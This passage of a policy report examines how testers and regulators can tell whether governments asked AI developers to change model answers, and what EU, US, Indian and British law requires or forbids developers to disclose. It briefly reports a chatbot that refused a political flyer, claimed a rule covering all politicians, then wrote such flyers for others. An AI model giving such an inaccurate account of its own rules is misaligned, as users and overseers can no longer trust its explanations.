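The model may have learned to refuse from its training data. News stories about criticism of the Thai king are often about people going to prison for it, so a model could come to associate the subject with crime and danger without anyone at Google intending this. Or Google may have been cautious. Developers commonly forbid their users to break local laws, and a company that trains a model to avoid helping with illegal acts may get refusals like this one without discussing Thailand. A Thai official may also have asked Google for the refusal. These causes can combine, for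 instance if fine-tuning strengthens a habit the model had already picked up from its data.

The test result therefore doesn't change the probability of a government request very much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a request influenced how a model treats a certain king. They expect frequent refusals 90% of the time if there was a request, and 40% of the time if there wasn't, because data or caution could also cause them. The model then refuses frequently. With *R* for a request and *F* for frequent refusals, the new probability is

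$$\Pr(R \mid F) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.2$$

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. The refusals raise the probability of a government request only from 10% to 20%. For stronger evidence, a tester needs a result that would be unlikely without a request, and such results are hard to find.

A model's own explanation can't establish whether a government requested a change, because the model has no record of how its developer trained it. In the Board's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan and wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini's mention of lèse-majesté shows that the model has information about the law, but not that Thailand asked Google to enforce it.

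Some comparisons can narrow down the cause.

| What the tester compares | What a difference would suggest | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot used inside and outside a country | The developer restricts answers by location | Whether an official asked or the developer's lawyers decided |
| An open model before and after its developer's fine-tuning | The later training caused the refusals | Who wanted that training |
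| Answers in two languages | Training texts in the two languages differ | Whether state media or other writing is responsible |
| Flyers for a protest in Bangkok and one in Brisbane | The model is weighing the danger to protesters | Whether anyone outside the company encouraged this |
| Versions from before and after an official's threat | The threat may have had an effect | Whether another change in the same release was responsible |

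The consistency of a refusal is a weaker clue. The Board suspects that associations from training data explain some of the less stable differences, while more consistent behavior probably comes from later stages of training. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer against Xi Jinping in all five attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro refused in three of five. If the Board is right, Llama's refusals are more likely to result from something Meta did than Gemini's are from something Google did. But five attempts are too few to rely on, and even a good estimate of the refusal rate would show only which stage of training caused the refusals, not who asked for the change.

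Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favorable to China in both English and Chinese, whereas the American models' answers depended more on the language. This fits the fact that China regulates DeepSeek directly. But the company could also have used more Chinese state media in its training data, or its staff could have anticipated what regulators wanted.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They found the restriction without OpenAI's help and could easily reproduce it, but they could not work out the reason. Theories quickly spread, including that someone with that name had made a privacy request. OpenAI then said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Outsiders cannot check that explanation either, but until OpenAI gave it, they could only guess.

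The distinction between causes also matters to regulators. Calvert compares the Board's findings with a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 on AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A regulator can use a refusal rate to help decide where to investigate, but it needs the company's documents or testimony from its staff to prove a secret motive.

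### What tests can verify once a request is public

Searching for unknown restrictions takes many prompts. Repeating the Board's experiment for all 193 members of the United Nations would take 270,200, and these would cover only leaders and governments. Wars, religions, minorities and companies would each need their own prompts. Once a developer has disclosed a request, testers know which subject to ask about.

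Testers can check whether a restriction applies only where the developer says it does. If the developer says that a filter affects users in one country, testers elsewhere should get ordinary answers. Testers in that country can check how often the promised notice appears. They can also test again after the restriction is supposed to have ended.

Testers can also check a developer's claim that it refused a demand. In the invented Tessarian example, the interior ministry wanted the model to call the Reform Party extremist, and the developer declined. Suppose a tester asks the model 200 varied questions about the party, and no answer uses the label. By a common rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 1.5% here. The developer could still have made a subtler change, such as having the model describe the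 party more coldly than its rivals, so the tester should compare how the model describes other parties.

Finding no difference between a model's Chinese and English answers would be weak evidence that state media hadn't influenced them. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could remove the gap between languages by translating questions behind the scenes or by extensive fine-tuning. State media might still be influencing the answers in both languages. Testers therefore also need a standard that doesn't come from the model, such as a set of facts that a fair answer should contain.

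A behavioral test can give outsiders a precise question to ask a developer, but it cannot show that the developer's list of government requests is complete. If a developer reports no request from Thailand but its model refuses to criticize the Thai king 80% of the time, an assessor can ask to see the training examples, filter rules and any correspondence with Thai officials. The developer might then be able to show that the refusals came from its training data, and it could fix them without negotiating with anyone.

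## What the law already requires or forbids developers to publish

An assessor can read a developer's correspondence with officials only if the developer shares it voluntarily or a law requires it to. No law in the EU or the United States appears to require developers to publish every government request to change a model. A few laws require them to publish similar information, and others forbid them to mention certain requests.

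### Orders from EU member states

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on companies that transmit, store or help people find content online. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires these companies to publish a report at least once a year. The report must give the number of orders they received from member states' authorities, sorted by country and type of illegal content, and the median time they took to act on them. Most small companies are exempt.

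Article 15 specifically mentions orders under Article 9, which require a company to act against specific items of illegal content, and orders under Article 10, which require it to provide information about specific users. Under the final text of the law (Council of the EU, 2022), an Article 9 order must cite its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, identify the authority and say where to find the content, for example with an exact web address. The company must tell the authority what it did. It must also tell the affected user about the order, the reasons for it and how to challenge it, although the authority can postpone that notice. Regulators in all the member states get a copy of the order, but the public learns only how many orders the company received.

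OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the company received no orders of either kind in 2025. The lack of orders about users is slightly surprising, because OpenAI separately reported hundreds of government requests for user data that year. Either none of those requests came from an EU authority, or OpenAI did not consider the ones that did to be Article 10 orders.

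The zero is also compatible with the Dutch data protection authority's call in October 2025 for an end to voting advice from chatbots. This was a request from a member state to change model behavior, made during the reporting period, but it wasn't a binding order, so OpenAI had no duty to count it.

OpenAI's definition of orders includes only legally binding ones issued under Article 9 or 10. Article 15 is broader and covers orders from member states "including" those two kinds. A court order based on another law might therefore belong in the report even though it falls outside OpenAI's definition.

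OpenAI evidently expects governments outside the EU to ask for removals too. Its portal for EU authorities also takes "other governmental submissions to remove content", according to its help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI publishes no count of those submissions, though the DSA doesn't forbid it from doing so.

### What changed when the EU designated ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Its press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine. The threshold for that category is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and has since raised the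 figure for ChatGPT search to about 185.6 million.

The additional duties begin four months after notification. The European Commission gives the start date as January 2027, and PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. OpenAI must then report at least every six months instead of every year. Under Article 42, its first report is due within two months of the start date, so it should appear by about the beginning of March 2027. The standard form for these reports, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has a section for member-state orders.

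The new risk assessments may be more informative than the count. OpenAI will have to assess how its service affects fundamental rights, elections and public security, submit to independent audits and publish the results, though it can remove confidential information first. If a government had persuaded OpenAI to play down an opposition party, a competent auditor should treat that as a risk to elections, even if no one had issued an order.

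It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) takes a somewhat broader view, noting that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

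The second reading seems better, because the same model writes ChatGPT's search answers and handles the conversation. If fine-tuning makes the model evasive about a minister, it will probably also be evasive when it answers from search results.

### Would an order to retrain a model count?

The DSA's reporting rules are poorly suited to AI models. Article 15 requires reports on "content moderation", which the law defines as action against illegal or forbidden content "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users. ChatGPT's users provide prompts, files and custom chatbots, but the model writes the answers. An Article 9 order must also identify specific items, which is possible for a published custom chatbot but not for answers the model has yet to write.

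Lawyers disagree about how to classify ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is the first step in applying the law. *Between Search and Platform*, a January 2026 paper, treats it as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that it fits any of the law's three main categories (transmitting, caching and hosting). He also noted that developers implement some content policies technically instead of writing them down as rules, which makes them harder to report.

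Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were someone else's content. If the answers are OpenAI's own content, OpenAI loses that protection but has a better argument that changing them isn't content moderation and doesn't belong in the report.

Two decent arguments support the other side. One is the word "including" in Article 15. The other is that recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, recognizes that courts and agencies can order a company to prevent an infringement as well as end one. A filter is an obvious way to prevent one. Courts have begun to issue such orders. In September 2025, a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading Grok's false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. To comply,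 xAI has to keep Grok from repeating the claim in new answers, however users phrase their questions.

The table applies these readings to five invented requests.

| Request | Would OpenAI have to count it under Article 15? |
|---|---|
| A Belgian court orders OpenAI to remove a custom chatbot that a user published | Yes |
| An Austrian court orders OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from repeating a false claim about a politician | Perhaps, if the article covers orders outside Articles 9 and 10 |
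| A minister in a member state phones to ask for kinder answers about the government | No, because a call is not an order |
| The European Commission tells OpenAI to reduce a risk to elections | No, because the Commission is not a member state's authority, though it must publish its main enforcement decisions |
| The UAE asks for changes to the ChatGPT that its residents use | No, because the UAE is not a member state |

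Only the second case depends on an unsettled point of law. The Commission could settle it by stating that binding orders to retrain, instruct or filter a model count as orders. That would still not cover the last three requests, which resemble most known cases more closely than the first two do.

### What the AI Act shows to a regulator

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, but most of the information it requires goes to officials. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and to give customers who build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers must also publish a summary of the training data. If a ministry supplied a large set of documents, the summary might mention it. The summary would not include an instruction to avoid a subject, because an instruction isn't training data.

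The code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, goes further for the most capable models. Under the code, developers send the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt and the list of topics the model should refuse. They have to publish a summary of that report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. So the AI Office could learn that a model refuses questions about a royal family, but it wouldn't necessarily learn who wanted this, and it might not be free to tell anyone. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the list of refused topics.

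The Act also applies only to models on the EU market and excludes systems used exclusively for defense or national security. The Act would not cover a version of ChatGPT built for Emirati ministries unless someone also offered that version in the EU.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The report would include a rule that customers may not use the model for weapons work, but not a change that softened the model's tone about a president, because the statute is about disasters, not political speech. The largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act,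 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach.

SB 53 allows large developers to remove trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or national security from the safety documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This rule would also work well for disclosing government requests, because it requires developers to acknowledge that they left something out. The Global Network Initiative's "where feasible" wording does not require this.

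California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train a generative AI system, including the sources or owners of the datasets. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer that fine-tuned a model on 300 example answers from a foreign ministry might have to name the ministry as a source. But the law covers only systems that Californians can use, and the summary can be quite general.

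A state that wanted to go further would face a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court thought that this forced companies to express opinions on contentious subjects. A law that made developers report facts about the government's actions, such as that an agency sent a letter on 4 May and the company agreed to it, would have a better chance of surviving. A state would still be wise to draft the law narrowly, because requiring developers to say whether a request was "censorship" would invite the same challenge.

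### Federal purchasing rules

The US government asks its own suppliers for more. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order tells the Office of Management and Budget to write purchasing guidance that lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgments, for instance through its system prompt, specifications or test results.

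The office's December 2025 guidance turned this into a list of documents. At a minimum, an agency should get the supplier's acceptable use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. For riskier purchases, it can ask about training, system prompts, filters and tests for bias. Honest answers would probably reveal a foreign government's political restriction if it affected the model the agency was buying.

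The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, came closest to asking developers directly whether they had changed a model at a government's request. In March 2026 it sought comment on a draft contract clause that would require suppliers to disclose whether they had modified or configured an AI system to comply with a regulatory framework other than the federal government's. A developer that had changed its model to satisfy EU law would have to tell the agency. Because the clause refers to a "framework", it might not cover an informal request from a foreign minister or a term in a sovereign AI deal.

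The clause would also tell the United States about other governments' influence without revealing the United States' own. The same draft would bar suppliers' systems from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies, which is itself a government request to change what a model does. That request is public because GSA published the draft.

All these disclosures go to the agency buying the model. The public would have to request them under the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for commercial and classified information. Developers could avoid the delay of a request by publishing the disclosures themselves.

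### India's confidential blocking orders

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government order the blocking of online information on grounds such as security and public order. Rule 16 of the 2009 blocking rules, the country's most important secrecy rule, requires strict confidentiality about all requests, complaints and the actions taken on them.

Section 69A covers information "generated" in a computer as well as information stored there, so the government could argue that it applies to a chatbot's answers. But its orders go to "intermediaries", and whether a chatbot's developer is one is as unclear in India as in Europe. The power is also to block information, which fits an order to filter a chatbot's answers much better than an order to retrain the model or make it praise a minister.

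In practice, X has been able to disclose Indian government orders without publishing their text. In February 2024, it announced that the government had ordered it to act on specific accounts and posts, that it disagreed, and that legal restrictions prevented it from publishing the orders. In May 2025, it announced orders to block more than 8,000 accounts. These statements don't prove that the law allows this much disclosure, because no court seems to have tested one against rule 16. A smaller company with staff in Delhi might not want to be the first test case.

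The secrecy is less strict for people whose content the government blocks. The Supreme Court upheld the blocking system in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because the government has to record its reasons in writing, so that they can be challenged in court. In 2022, the Delhi High Court told the government to give Tanul Thakur, whose satirical website about dowries it had blocked, a copy of the order and a hearing. When a filter removes a paragraph from a chatbot's answer, there is no one in Thakur's position to challenge the removal in court.

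Rule 16 applies only to the blocking procedure. It would not stop a developer from discussing a minister's complaint or the public advice on AI that the Indian government issued in March 2024. So if Indian officials informally influenced Gemini's answers about Modi, rule 16 does not explain Google's silence about it.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain has the best-documented example of a secret demand to change a product. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants, for instance by removing its own encryption. A senior judge must approve the notice. Section 255 forbids the company and its staff to reveal the notice's existence or contents without the government's permission.

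The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice the month before. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts a user's cloud backups so that even Apple can't read them. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Britain wanted access to the backups of users anywhere in the world. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Without mentioning a notice, Apple said that it was disappointed, that existing users would eventually have to turn the setting off, and that it had never built a back door into its products.

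Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which held a private hearing in March. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused. In April they published the parties' names and the general nature of the claim, but said this neither confirmed nor denied the press reports. In August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice, limited to British users.

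So the public learned of the demand from a leak, a product announcement, a tribunal and a foreign official, but not from anyone who could explain it. Apple was still able to act within the law by publicly withdrawing the feature, naming the country and going to court. It had also criticized these powers in evidence to Parliament in 2024, before the reported notice made it subject to the secrecy rule.

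Apple's first option, withdrawing the feature, would be much less useful to an AI developer. Advanced Data Protection is a named setting, and people noticed when it disappeared. If a secret order required a developer to make its model vaguer about a subject, the developer would have nothing comparable to withdraw except the whole chatbot.

A capability notice under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act is unlikely to be used to change a model's behavior, because such notices have to serve surveillance. One could require an AI company to keep conversations readable, but not to make its chatbot favor the government. The Act also allows national security notices, which are broader and equally secret, so outsiders cannot know whether one has ever concerned an AI model.

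Under a rule like section 255, a developer can't safely write "we have received one British notice that we can't describe". It could instead state in every report, for every country, that the list omits any request the law forbids it to mention. That statement would be true whether or not such a request existed, so it wouldn't reveal whether the developer had received one. Readers would at least know that a count of zero might be incomplete, and the developer would avoid making a false statement.

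### Twitter's lawsuit and the permitted bands

The United States allows companies to publish only approximate totals of the secret demands they receive for user data. These are mainly national security letters, which let the FBI obtain certain records without a judge's approval, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Both usually come with a ban on disclosure. Since 2015, a federal statute has given companies four ways to report the totals.

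| Width of the band | Period | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, starting with 0–999 | Six months | Letters and several types of court order, separately |
| 500, starting with 0–499 | Six months | Letters, orders for content and other orders, separately |
| 250, starting with 0–249 | Six months | Everything together |
| 100, starting with 0–99 | One year | Everything together |

A company that wants a narrower band has to give up detail about the types of demand or report less often. OpenAI's "0–249" comes from the third row, and readers can't tell from it whether the company received one demand or 200.

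Twitter thought it had a constitutional right to publish more exact figures. In 2014, it sent the government a draft report with its actual numbers for the second half of 2013, and officials replied that the numbers were classified. Twitter sued that October. It lost in the district court in 2020 and in the federal appeals court in March 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech, but accepted that exact figures could help adversaries work out which services the authorities were watching and move to others. The judges relied partly on classified explanations that Twitter's lawyers never saw.

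That reasoning carries over poorly to requests about model behavior. Revealing that an agency wanted gentler answers about tariffs doesn't tell a suspect that the FBI is reading their messages. The court also stressed that Twitter had learned the information through a confidential government process, which most requests to change an answer don't involve. The statutory bands don't apply to these requests either, so a developer has no legal reason to report their number as a range.

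Classified work is the clear exception. A company that adapts a model for a secret military network can't describe the classified terms, and it normally needs approval to publish anything about the contract. It could still publish what the agency has already announced and ask permission to say more, as OpenAI presumably did when it released parts of its Pentagon agreement.

Some companies have used a warrant canary, a statement that they have received no secret government order, which they remove if they receive one. In 2013, Apple stated in a transparency report that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which then allowed secret demands for business records. Later reports omitted the statement. Reddit dropped a similar statement from its report for 2015. An AI developer could state with each new model that no government had secretly required it to change the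 model's answers, and omit the statement if that stopped being true. But an omission is ambiguous, since a company might also remove the statement out of legal caution, and American courts haven't decided whether the method is legal. Australia has banned it for warrants that target journalists' sources.

American law does not require companies to keep ordinary pressure from officials secret, so OpenAI could name the government when it limited the release of GPT-5.6. In August 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to a congressional committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed the company in 2021 to remove posts about COVID-19, including humor and satire. No law had required him to wait three years. By then the posts were old and the administration had five months left in office, so people who might have wanted to know in 2021 could do very little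 with the information.
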